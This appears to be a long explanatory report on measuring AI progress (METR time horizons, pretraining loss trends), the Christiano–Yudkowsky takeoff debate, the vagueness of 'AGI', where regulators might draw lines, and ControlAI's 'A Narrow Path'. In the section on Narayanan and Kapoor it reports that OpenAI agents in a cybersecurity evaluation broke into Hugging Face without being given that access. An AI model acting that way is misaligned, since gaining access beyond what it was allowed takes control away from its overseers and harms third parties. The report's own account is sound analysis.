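| Reliability at each step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps | Length it completes half the time |
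|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | Practically 0% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 693 steps |

Between the first row and the second, single-step accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, but someone who tried only the 50-step task would see AI go from useless to useful. The 500-step task is still almost impossible in the second row and becomes feasible in the third.

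The last column grows about tenfold each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten. So if developers remove the same share of the remaining errors every year, the length of task a model can manage will grow exponentially.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something close to that last column, but in human working time instead of steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which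 that chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has since grown faster. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might raise the horizon to eight hours by then, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

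Later values are higher and much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Taken at face value, the two figures imply a doubling time of about two months. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its true value may be barely above its predecessor's or more than ten times as high. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few tasks that long and had only estimated the human times for many of them. She still concluded that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 was much too low.

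By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

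The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In other fields, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so a single horizon can't describe a model's abilities across fields.

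The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a constant rate would seem to jump through the first range and then slow down.

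METR's results also show where the step-by-step arithmetic fails. If every step carried the same small risk, GPT-5 should have succeeded about half the time on any task near its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of this difference must come from whether the model has the skill each task needs. Real agents can also notice and fix their mistakes, which the arithmetic doesn't account for.

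### The faster fall in training loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits the results with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by about 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

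The loss is measured in logarithms of probability. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that the newest model typically gave to the correct next fragment of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17% a year. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in six months as it did in three and a half years at the old rate.

A faster trend is a change of slope, whereas a jump is a change of level, in which one model lands far from the line its predecessors followed. METR's fit uses two lines that meet, which can represent only a change of slope, so it can't rule out a jump. The individual models suggest that there wasn't one big jump. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were almost three years apart. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, had fallen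 a long way by GPT-6.2, and is lower still in an unreleased model. This sustained run of improvements looks more like a change of slope.

The estimated size of the change depends on how the curve is fitted. METR puts it at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits the code sample is small.

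There may also be a mundane cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. OpenAI's president described the model that followed, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the fast period is largely OpenAI catching up after an unusually slow one. Anthropic's record gives that some support. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

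Success on tasks did not speed up at the same time. Techkoll reports that neither METR's capability index nor that of the research group Epoch AI shows a break in early 2026. Each index combines many test results into one number. Part of the reason is that this loss measures only the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as written reasoning, and that this skill can raise test scores while loss hardly changes.

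Epoch AI found that progress on tasks had sped up earlier, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. On that measure, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not targeted.

Even this acceleration may have been less general than it looks. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist breaks Epoch AI's index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each sped up only once. That pattern fits the two companies adopting the same new training method at different times. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration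 at 1.9-fold since that month. METR thought that AI's help with research probably drove much of it, but had no decisive evidence.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the same data also fit a sudden gain with Anthropic's larger Mythos model, followed by improvement at 1.63 times the old rate. The graph includes too few models to show reliably whether progress jumped or only sped up.

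### Effects on the world

People's work has changed less than you would expect from the test scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met its standard for an employee. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

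*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the time horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap could come from Naam's conversion of capability index scores into METR's units. The rest may arise because real work depends on context and on other people, which METR's self-contained tasks leave out.

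The effects of AI can lag now and still arrive suddenly later. Suppose a report takes an hour to write and half an hour to check. If a model writes the report but staff still have to check it, the company saves half an hour, whether the model is 80% or 98% reliable. If the company stops checking at 99%, staff time drops from half an hour to nothing, so the last percentage point saves as much time as all the earlier progress.

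### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the 2000s that AI will probably break sharply with earlier trends at some point. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he compared this break to the first nuclear reactor. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and the reaction grows or dies out depending on how many new neutrons each one leads to on average. At an average of 0.99, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about seven after 500 rounds, while at 1.01 they multiply to about 145,000. Even if the operators raise the average smoothly, the reaction switches from dying out to growing when the average passes 1. Yudkowsky expected a similar change once AI became good enough at improving itself.

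Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, expected continuous progress. He argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Many companies will be competing to find improvements, so there shouldn't be a huge, cheap one that everybody has missed. He also proposed a test, predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in history.

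Yudkowsky mainly objected that competition can't exhaust ideas nobody knows how to look for. He also thought that regulation and slow adoption might keep AI's effect on economic output small until very late, in which case the economic warning Christiano expected would never come.

### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for jumps is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species had a common ancestor perhaps six or seven million years ago, and their brains have much the same structure, though the human brain is about three times as large. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees have made no progress towards spaceflight. If a modest change to a brain had such a large effect, a modest change to an AI might too.

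Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for engineering ability. Easy improvements in general reasoning may have been available but brought them little benefit. Once such reasoning became useful to human ancestors, it improved quickly. AI companies, by contrast, constantly select for useful ability and would take easy improvements as they appeared.

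Culture weakens the comparison further. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but far simpler technology. Much of the difference is knowledge that people built up over generations through language. A language model receives a large part of that knowledge in its first round of training, so AI can't make the same leap that humans made when they began to accumulate it.

The weak point in Christiano's reply is its assumption that developers can aim for the abilities they want. In the first stage of training, they train the model to predict text, and useful abilities emerge in an order they don't choose. Yudkowsky made this point about OpenAI's loss data in November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale of loss.

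The human brain also grew slowly when measured in generations. It took roughly three million years, or over 100,000 generations, to triple in size, so no child was ever much cleverer than its parents because of this growth. Both men can cite this history as support, since the biological change was smooth but its effects on the planet were abrupt.

### How the predictions look now

Christiano's picture fits the years since 2019 better than Yudkowsky's. Weak versions of most abilities came before strong ones and already had commercial value, and time horizons have grown exponentially, with some changes in the rate. Chatbots have spent several years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, above most people at some tasks and below them at others. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that an AI might cross that range very quickly, because the two levels are nearly the same point on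 the scale of possible minds.

Yudkowsky has predicted the speed of progress somewhat better than Christiano. In 2021 they chose the International Mathematical Olympiad as a near-term test on which their predictions differed. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. General models reached it in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and it concerns how soon AI would succeed in one field, not whether the ability would arrive in a jump.

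Neither man's central prediction has been tested yet. World output has not doubled in four years, and no AI has set off the runaway growth that Yudkowsky compared to a reactor. He expected the jump at a threshold that AI had not yet reached, so smooth progress up to now is only weak evidence against him and no evidence for him.

### What a smooth curve can show

A smooth curve shows that each model is only a little better than the one before at whatever the curve measures, so people who test for the right ability will probably see a poor version of it before a good one. But the curve doesn't show that its first and last models are the same kind of system. A jump doesn't show that they differ in kind either, because a scoring rule, an uneven scale or a company catching up after falling behind can each produce one. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70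 Years*, doubt that benchmark curves can settle whether AI's latest burst of progress reflects a new kind of system or only more money.

At least in simple cases, knowing how a system gets its answers can settle the question. The network that learned clock arithmetic started with something like a stored table, which cannot answer sums missing from its training data, and ended with a method that works for every sum. If any two things in machine learning differ in kind, these do, yet the network moved from one to the other through thousands of tiny adjustments. Nobody yet knows whether large language models have made a similar change in how they reason, because researchers understand far less about how they work internally.

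## If progress is gradual, is there still a line?

The network that learned clock arithmetic changed in kind, although no single adjustment made much difference to it. Many people still think that gradual progress does away with the line between narrow AI and AGI. Their reasoning, the blurring argument, goes like this:

1. A program that can only play Go is not AGI.
2. AI gets better in small steps.
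3. No small step turns a system that is not AGI into one that is.
4. So AI will never become AGI, however long it keeps getting better.

Few people believe this conclusion. A system that could do all the thinking of a capable person would be AGI by almost any definition, and small steps might well lead to one. People who accept the premises therefore tend to conclude instead that "AGI" marks no real difference, and so that wanting better AI but no AGI is not a definite request.

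### The paradox of the heap

Philosophers call this form of argument the sorites paradox, from the Greek for "heap". It is more than 2,300 years old, and historians usually credit it to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap either. The argument works with any vague term, such as "tall" or "bald", meaning one that has clear cases on both sides but no exact point where it starts to apply.

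The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the argument works equally well in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, so do 999,999, and so on down to a single grain. Similarly, an AI system that can do everything capable people can would still be AGI if it lost the ability to identify birdsong. If it kept losing one small ability at a time until it could only play Go, the same reasoning would imply that a Go program is AGI. The argument must be flawed if it "proves" both that AGI can never exist and that AlphaGo already was AGI. The flaw can't be specific to AI, because the same problem arises with heaps of grain.

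The Fallacy Files' *The Fallacy of the Heap* lists two mistaken conclusions that people draw from a lack of sharp lines. One is that the two ends of the series don't really differ, and the other is that the thing at one end doesn't exist. People draw both conclusions about AGI.

The comparison with wheat isn't perfect. It depends on each step being small, so a big enough jump in ability would provide a natural place for a line. Heaps also differ mainly in their number of grains, whereas AI models differ in many ways at once. A new model may be much better at mathematics but no better at remembering last week's work, so the order in which models are released doesn't show how close each one is to AGI.

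### What is wrong with the third premise

Most philosophers who work on vagueness reject some version of premise 3, but they disagree about why it fails.

Timothy Williamson and others think vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find. On this view, adding one particular grain turns a collection of grains into a heap, and one particular improvement has produced or will produce the first AGI. Williamson holds that people's use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too complex for anyone to work out. Even supporters admit the view is hard to believe.

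Williamson argues that when our knowledge is inexact, we can know that a word applies to a case only if it would also apply to a very slightly different case. The first AGI fails that condition, since the model just before it was not AGI. On this view, nobody could know that the first AGI was AGI, and a government that waited to act until it was certain a model was AGI would act at least one model too late.

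A more popular view, supervaluationism, is that people have never settled exactly what vague words mean. Supervaluationists consider every reasonable way of making a word precise. They count a sentence as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "Stockfish is AGI" is false on every reasonable definition of AGI. "GPT-6 Astra is AGI" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither. Each precise definition makes one step decisive, so premise 3 is false, but which step is decisive depends on the definition. Critics find it odd that, on this theory, it can be true that some model was the first AGI without there being any model of which that is true.

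People's verdicts on recent models look like verdicts on a borderline case. The writer Robin Sloan declared in January 2026 that AGI had arrived, adding that "when exactly it arrived, we'll never know". Sloan's reason, quoted in Willison (2026), is that every earlier landmark system was trained for a particular purpose. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* states with equal certainty that the AI of the time was not AGI, but cannot say exactly what was missing. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, finds that AI clearly falls short of a definition that requires people to prefer hiring an AI for almost any job, but he doesn't mind if others call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI.

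Better tests would settle part of this disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes questions whose answers we lack the means to find from questions that our habits of language leave open. The first kind includes whether a model can do an accountant's job for six months, which somebody could find out by trying it. But no experiment will settle whether a model that fails at this can still be AGI, because our use of the term leaves that open.

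Borderline systems could be given their own category. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* proposes a stage between narrow and general AI, and the term "general-purpose AI" is already used in a similar way. A middle category can be useful, but it replaces one blurred boundary with two, one between narrow and adaptive AI and another between adaptive and general AI.

Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks. "This system is not AGI" is completely true of a system that can do none of them and completely false of one that can do them all, and it becomes a thousandth less true with each task in between. Premise 3 becomes 1,000 claims, such as "if a system that can do 500 tasks is not AGI, neither is one that can do 501". In a logic devised by Jan Łukasiewicz, an if-then claim falls short of complete truth by however much less true its second half is than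 its first. Each of the 1,000 claims is therefore 99.9% true, which explains why they all sound right. But the small losses add up when the claims are chained together, so the argument can start with a completely true statement and reach a completely false one.

This approach suits people who would rather ask how close a system is to AGI than whether it has reached it. A regulator might tighten safety requirements steadily as models improved, instead of imposing them all at once. But the approach needs a numerical measure of closeness, and there is no obvious way to get one. Two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness without either being simply redder than the other. Similarly, a model that is brilliant at mathematics but has no memory may be neither nearer to AGI nor further from it than a mediocre model that remembers everything.

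The philosopher Diana Raffman gives what seems the most natural account of how people use these words. Someone going down a list of ages from 60 to 20, saying whether each is old for a ballerina, could reasonably stop saying "old" at 33, 32 or 31½. Every competent speaker has to stop somewhere, so Premise 3 is false for each of them, but no speaker has to stop where another does. Raffman thinks the premise sounds true because people confuse it with the weaker, correct claim that any distinction between two nearly identical cases is arbitrary. That claim gives no reason to think that 20 and 60 are the same age, or that a Go program and a machine that could replace any office worker are the same sort of thing.

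A few philosophers accept the paradox and conclude that words like "heap", "bald" and "rich" apply to nothing. Someone who used this argument to dismiss AGI would have to dismiss wealth and poverty as well. If they think AGI is a worse concept than those, they need a reason other than its vague boundary.

### From predicting molecules to running a laboratory

Suppose a company has a model that predicts how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. This is narrow AI by any ordinary standard. The company then extends the system bit by bit.

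| Stage | What the system does | What people still do | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts binding | Everything else | |
| 2 | Picks the next experiments | Approve them, buy materials, do the laboratory work | Some judgment about what is worth testing |
| 3 | Orders the materials | Set the budget, do the laboratory work | Permission to spend money |
| 4 | Runs the laboratory | Choose the diseases and proteins to study | Control of equipment, and the ability to cope with surprises |
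| 5 | Chooses its own research questions | Read the results | Wider knowledge, and freedom to set its own direction |

The company can move between these stages as slowly as it likes. It might let the system spend $100 without approval, then $110, then $120, and nobody would say that an extra $10 had made it stop being narrow AI.

Ordering materials at stage 3 takes very little breadth, though many readers will want to stop calling the system narrow once it starts to act on the outside world. Software that reorders milk when a shop's stocks run low is extremely narrow. The system has gained autonomy, along with what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call power. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they distinguish a system's capability, meaning how well it solves the tasks it gets, from its power to change its surroundings, which depends on what people let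 it do. Their examples of power include ordering materials and directing experiments.

Stage 4 is a better place to draw the line. Running a laboratory takes more than following a timetable, because deliveries come late, chemicals turn out to be contaminated, and suppliers write to ask whether a substitute will do. A system that can handle whatever comes up has to read, negotiate and diagnose faults that nobody prepared it for. "One task or a small family of tasks" no longer plausibly describes what such a system does.

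How much breadth stage 5 adds depends on how the system chooses its questions. If it ranks proteins by a formula that its makers wrote, choosing is just one more prediction. If it can decide that a neglected disease deserves attention because of who suffers from it and what the existing treatment costs, it draws on medicine, economics and some ethics, and it is not narrow. It still might not be AGI, because it could be very bad at teaching a class or drafting a will.

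Danger doesn't increase neatly along the same scale. The stage 1 model could help a chemist design a poison, and the stage 3 system could buy the ingredients, even though both are narrow. People who want AI to stay narrow for safety may be relying on the wrong property.

The example also suggests that it is easier to draw a line around permissions than around abilities. The company knows the exact day it gave the system a purchasing account, but nobody knows when the system became good enough to use one sensibly.

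What a society allows AI to do can affect whether a system counts as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI can't do all of a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't allow. If AGI means outperforming people at most jobs, and similar limits apply to many jobs, the same model could count as AGI in one country but not in another with stricter rules.

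### The cloud from a distance and from inside

Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see that their route goes into the cloud and comes out above it. As they climb, a faint haze gradually thickens around them, and nobody can say which step took them into the cloud. The concept of the cloud was still useful, because it led them to take precautions such as roping themselves together. Ord thinks that AGI is like the cloud and superintelligence is like the clear air above it. In his view, both concepts help most when people are planning ahead, and much less once it is debatable whether AI has reached them. In March 2026, he thought it was already debatable whether AI had reached AGI.

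Differences between definitions of AGI matter more as AGI gets closer. Ord gives an 80% chance that AI with truly dramatic effects will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. With a range that wide, it hardly matters if two people's definitions are met a couple of years apart. But once systems that meet one definition are on sale, people are arguing about those couple of years.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud, but she is more willing to give up the term, which she calls almost useless at this stage. In the early 2000s the term only had to distinguish AGI from narrow AI, so it didn't need to be precise. She thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but well below human level at most things.

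Her main reason is that today's AI is much better at some things than others. If machines had progressed evenly from mouse to chimpanzee to human level, they might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, they met some while others remained far off. One person may now use "AGI" for a 2025 chatbot with a few tools, while another means AI that could run civilisation without us.

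This is a different problem from the heap. Two people who disagree about whether a man is tall can usually settle the matter by choosing a height, but a cut-off doesn't help if one of them is measuring height and the other weight. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* goes further and compares "general intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which are common in politics and art. Calling something a democracy both describes and praises it, so rival groups keep arguing over the word even when they agree on the facts. The comparison seems right for some arguments over AGI, but less so for those in which people mainly want to know whether they will keep their jobs.

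Ord and Toner both suggest asking about something more specific. Toner proposes milestones such as fully automated AI research, or AI that could maintain its own supply of energy and chips and so no longer need people. Ord looks for the point when AI could take over if its aims were hostile to ours, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress.

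These milestones aren't sharp either. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* objects that people will argue for years about whether AI "could take over", just as they have argued about AGI. Another, on LessWrong's copy, thinks Ord's three events might happen years apart. Both are right, but the milestones are still an improvement. Each concerns something people have reason to care about, so when they disagree over whether it has happened, they at least know what they are disagreeing about.

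### Reasons for dropping AGI altogether

Sam Altman objects that progress is too continuous for AGI to have a date. In a 2024 interview, he said that AGI was not a moment in time and that two people would "probably not agree on the month or even the year", according to Scientific American. The following year he told a business conference that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", because people define it differently and often change their own definitions. AI Magazine (2025) reports that he also described a move away from headline releases towards steady improvement.

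Altman has not been consistent about this. According to Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, he wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and by August he was calling the term not very useful. In July 2026 he announced that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived, though an expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, disagreed. These statements don't strictly contradict one another, because a gradual process can be over by some date. But someone who thinks AGI is too vague to discuss has little reason to be confident about the singularity.

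The definition has also mattered a great deal to his company. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft updated in October 2025. It let Microsoft keep the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI declared AGI. Because the term is vague, the companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

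Narayanan and Kapoor make a more developed case by comparing AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and because it changed the world at once. They argue that AGI will have neither property, since no level of ability has special significance and businesses will take decades to reorganise around AI, as they did around electricity. A system's effect on the world depends on what people later do with it, so we could tell only in retrospect that it had been AGI. They conclude that if a company announces tomorrow that it has built AGI, nobody should do anything differently.

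Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about announcements, but their argument is weaker on safety because it assumes that people decide how much power an AI system has. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had chosen to give them that access. A sufficiently capable system can obtain some power for itself, so capability and power are less separate than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They also accept that governments should have early warning of recursive self-improvement. This is a threshold of a kind, though they think it could come well before or well after AGI.

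The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the vagueness of "AGI" is convenient for the people who use the term. They say company leaders invoke AGI to attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. Officials and executives have promised that AI will fix homelessness or the climate, which gives everyone an excuse to put off dealing with them. Hanna and Bender also think such promises helped win support for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had just passed when they wrote.

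Much of this criticism of how people use the word is fair, but it doesn't show that AI can't match people at most cognitive tasks, since salesmen can exaggerate what a real product does. Hanna and Bender also object that chatbots are good only at predicting words, but predicting words includes a great many tasks.

They also mention a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could make $100 billion in profit. This definition is precise, but it doesn't put the line in a sensible place, because an advertising program would count as AGI if it could make that much money.

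### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI has already reached human level often accuse doubters of moving the goalposts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines master something once thought uniquely human, we decide it was merely mechanical. People came to see chess this way after Deep Blue. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 by convincing judges in conversation that it was human, but the news attracted little attention. A friend of *Scientific American*'s writer suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or better.

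It is sometimes right to change a test after someone passes it. If a driving examiner always uses the same route and a candidate passes by memorising every turn, the examiner should change the route, because the result exposed a flaw in the test and was poor evidence of the candidate's driving ability. Similarly, Deep Blue's victory at chess turned out to be poor evidence of broader ability.

It would be different if the examiner added a harder manoeuvre every time this particular candidate passed. To show that a revision is honest, critics should point to an ability that the old test was supposed to detect and the machine lacks. They should also announce the new test before they know the result, and be willing to apply it to people. ARC Prize does fairly well by this standard, since it measured how people did on its latest games and published the games while AI was still failing them. Vannacci's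 demand for behaviour that a model's mechanism can't explain does badly, because no program could ever satisfy it.

The Turing test is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers can build systems that pass such tests but lack humanlike minds. That is a good reason to stop using the test as evidence about what goes on inside a machine. But Turing proposed it to replace the question of whether machines can think, so critics who reply that a successful machine isn't really thinking are returning to the question he wanted to avoid.

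Definitions of AGI have also changed in ways that make it easier to reach. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics" and have a fight. A later proposal, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that AGI should be able to go into a stranger's house and make coffee. According to Melanie Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Chen and colleagues make a respectable case for leaving out physical abilities. Still, anyone who objects when sceptics raise the standard after a machine succeeds ought to be bothered by the timing of this change.

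Companies have reason to move the line for AGI whichever way suits them. Under Raffman's theory, people may stop at different points, but no one may change stopping place halfway through an argument. A company would be doing that if it told investors it had built AGI and then told a regulator that AGI was decades away.

### Choosing where to stop

If progress is gradual, there will be no clear signal that it is time to stop. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes an everyday version of the problem. Someone with an unpleasant job to do never minds whether they do it today or tomorrow, and so never does it. A dieter knows that one chocolate makes no difference. A company or government that considers each new model separately can likewise conclude each time that the new one is hardly more dangerous than the last.

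Deciding case by case is sometimes reasonable. If the benefits and harms of successive models simply added up, any model worth releasing alone would be worth releasing as part of a series. The method fails if serious harm appears only after many steps, especially if nobody can then undo it, or if the people who decide get the benefits while others bear the risks. Many people who want a line think AI is like this. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly disagree, which helps explain why they can do without a line.

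Societies often respond to problems like this by drawing a partly arbitrary line, such as a voting age or a speed limit. Nothing special happens to a car between 30 and 31 miles per hour, but lawmakers choose a number because drivers and courts need to know what is legal. The choice is arbitrary only within a range. On a residential street, a speed limit of 28 or 33 would work about as well as 30, but a limit of 90 would not. In Raffman's terms, lawmakers pick one of several permissible stopping places and make it binding, although the meaning of the word does not require that particular one.

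Such a line should perhaps be set early, because people agree on a rule more easily while all the systems it would forbid are still hypothetical. Once a system exists, its owners and customers would lose from a ban, and a blurred definition lets them dispute whether the ban applies. If Williamson is right about margins for error, anyone who waits to be certain where the line is will cross it first. Ord makes a related point about planning for advanced AI in general. He argues that the uncertainty probably won't lift until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will be available. He compares officials who assume that advanced AI will come late to a mayor who is told the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

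An early line also has drawbacks. It forbids some systems that would have been harmless and useful, and developers will build systems that fall just short of it. In the drug-design example, requiring a person to approve every order might cost the company a few salaries, while forbidding AI to pick experiments could delay medicines. Supporters can reply that a legislature can relax a strict rule later, whereas nobody may be able to reverse a loss of control. That is a strong argument if the danger is real, although laws often stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. A speed limit is also easier to set than a limit on AI, because a car's speed is a single number and AI has no equivalent measure.

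It may already be too late to settle on a line for AGI before anyone reaches it. Ord and Toner both say the best models have reached the region where reasonable people disagree about whether they are AGI. Toner thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for the term to be useful, though in mathematics the distance has shrunk since she wrote. A government that wants to set a line in advance could still set one at superintelligence, or base one on permissions that companies have not yet given their systems.

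## How does "A Narrow Path" separate the AI it permits from the AI it forbids?

In October 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. The plan would also limit what AI systems may do, but much AI development would continue in the meantime. It uses four conditions to separate the AI it permits from the AI it forbids, and only one of them concerns how general a system is.

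### What the plan is for

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the plan in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He thinks companies could build superintelligence within 3 to 15 years, before anyone knows how to control it, and that this would probably cause human extinction. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, a period he chose partly because governments build institutions slowly. A specific aim also makes the plan easier to check, because almost any safety measure might help a little, but people can assess whether a set of measures would be enough to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

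The plan has three phases:

- Phase 0, Safety, consists of national laws and regulators that would keep superintelligence from being built.
- Phase 1, Stability, adds an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also adds a joint laboratory called GUARD, which could do riskier research than private companies and would share the results with member countries once it had shown they were safe.
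- Phase 2, Flourishing, is for developing a science of intelligence and using it to build "transformative AI", which could automate a great deal of work but would remain a tool under human control.

The four conditions belong to Phase 0.

A year earlier, Miotti (2023) had proposed in *Taking control* a global cap on the computing power used to train any one system, a multinational AGI consortium, and compulsory safety evaluations. *A Narrow Path* keeps limits on computing power but relies on them less. Miotti calls computing power the best available stand-in for intelligence, but points out that AI can improve without more of it.

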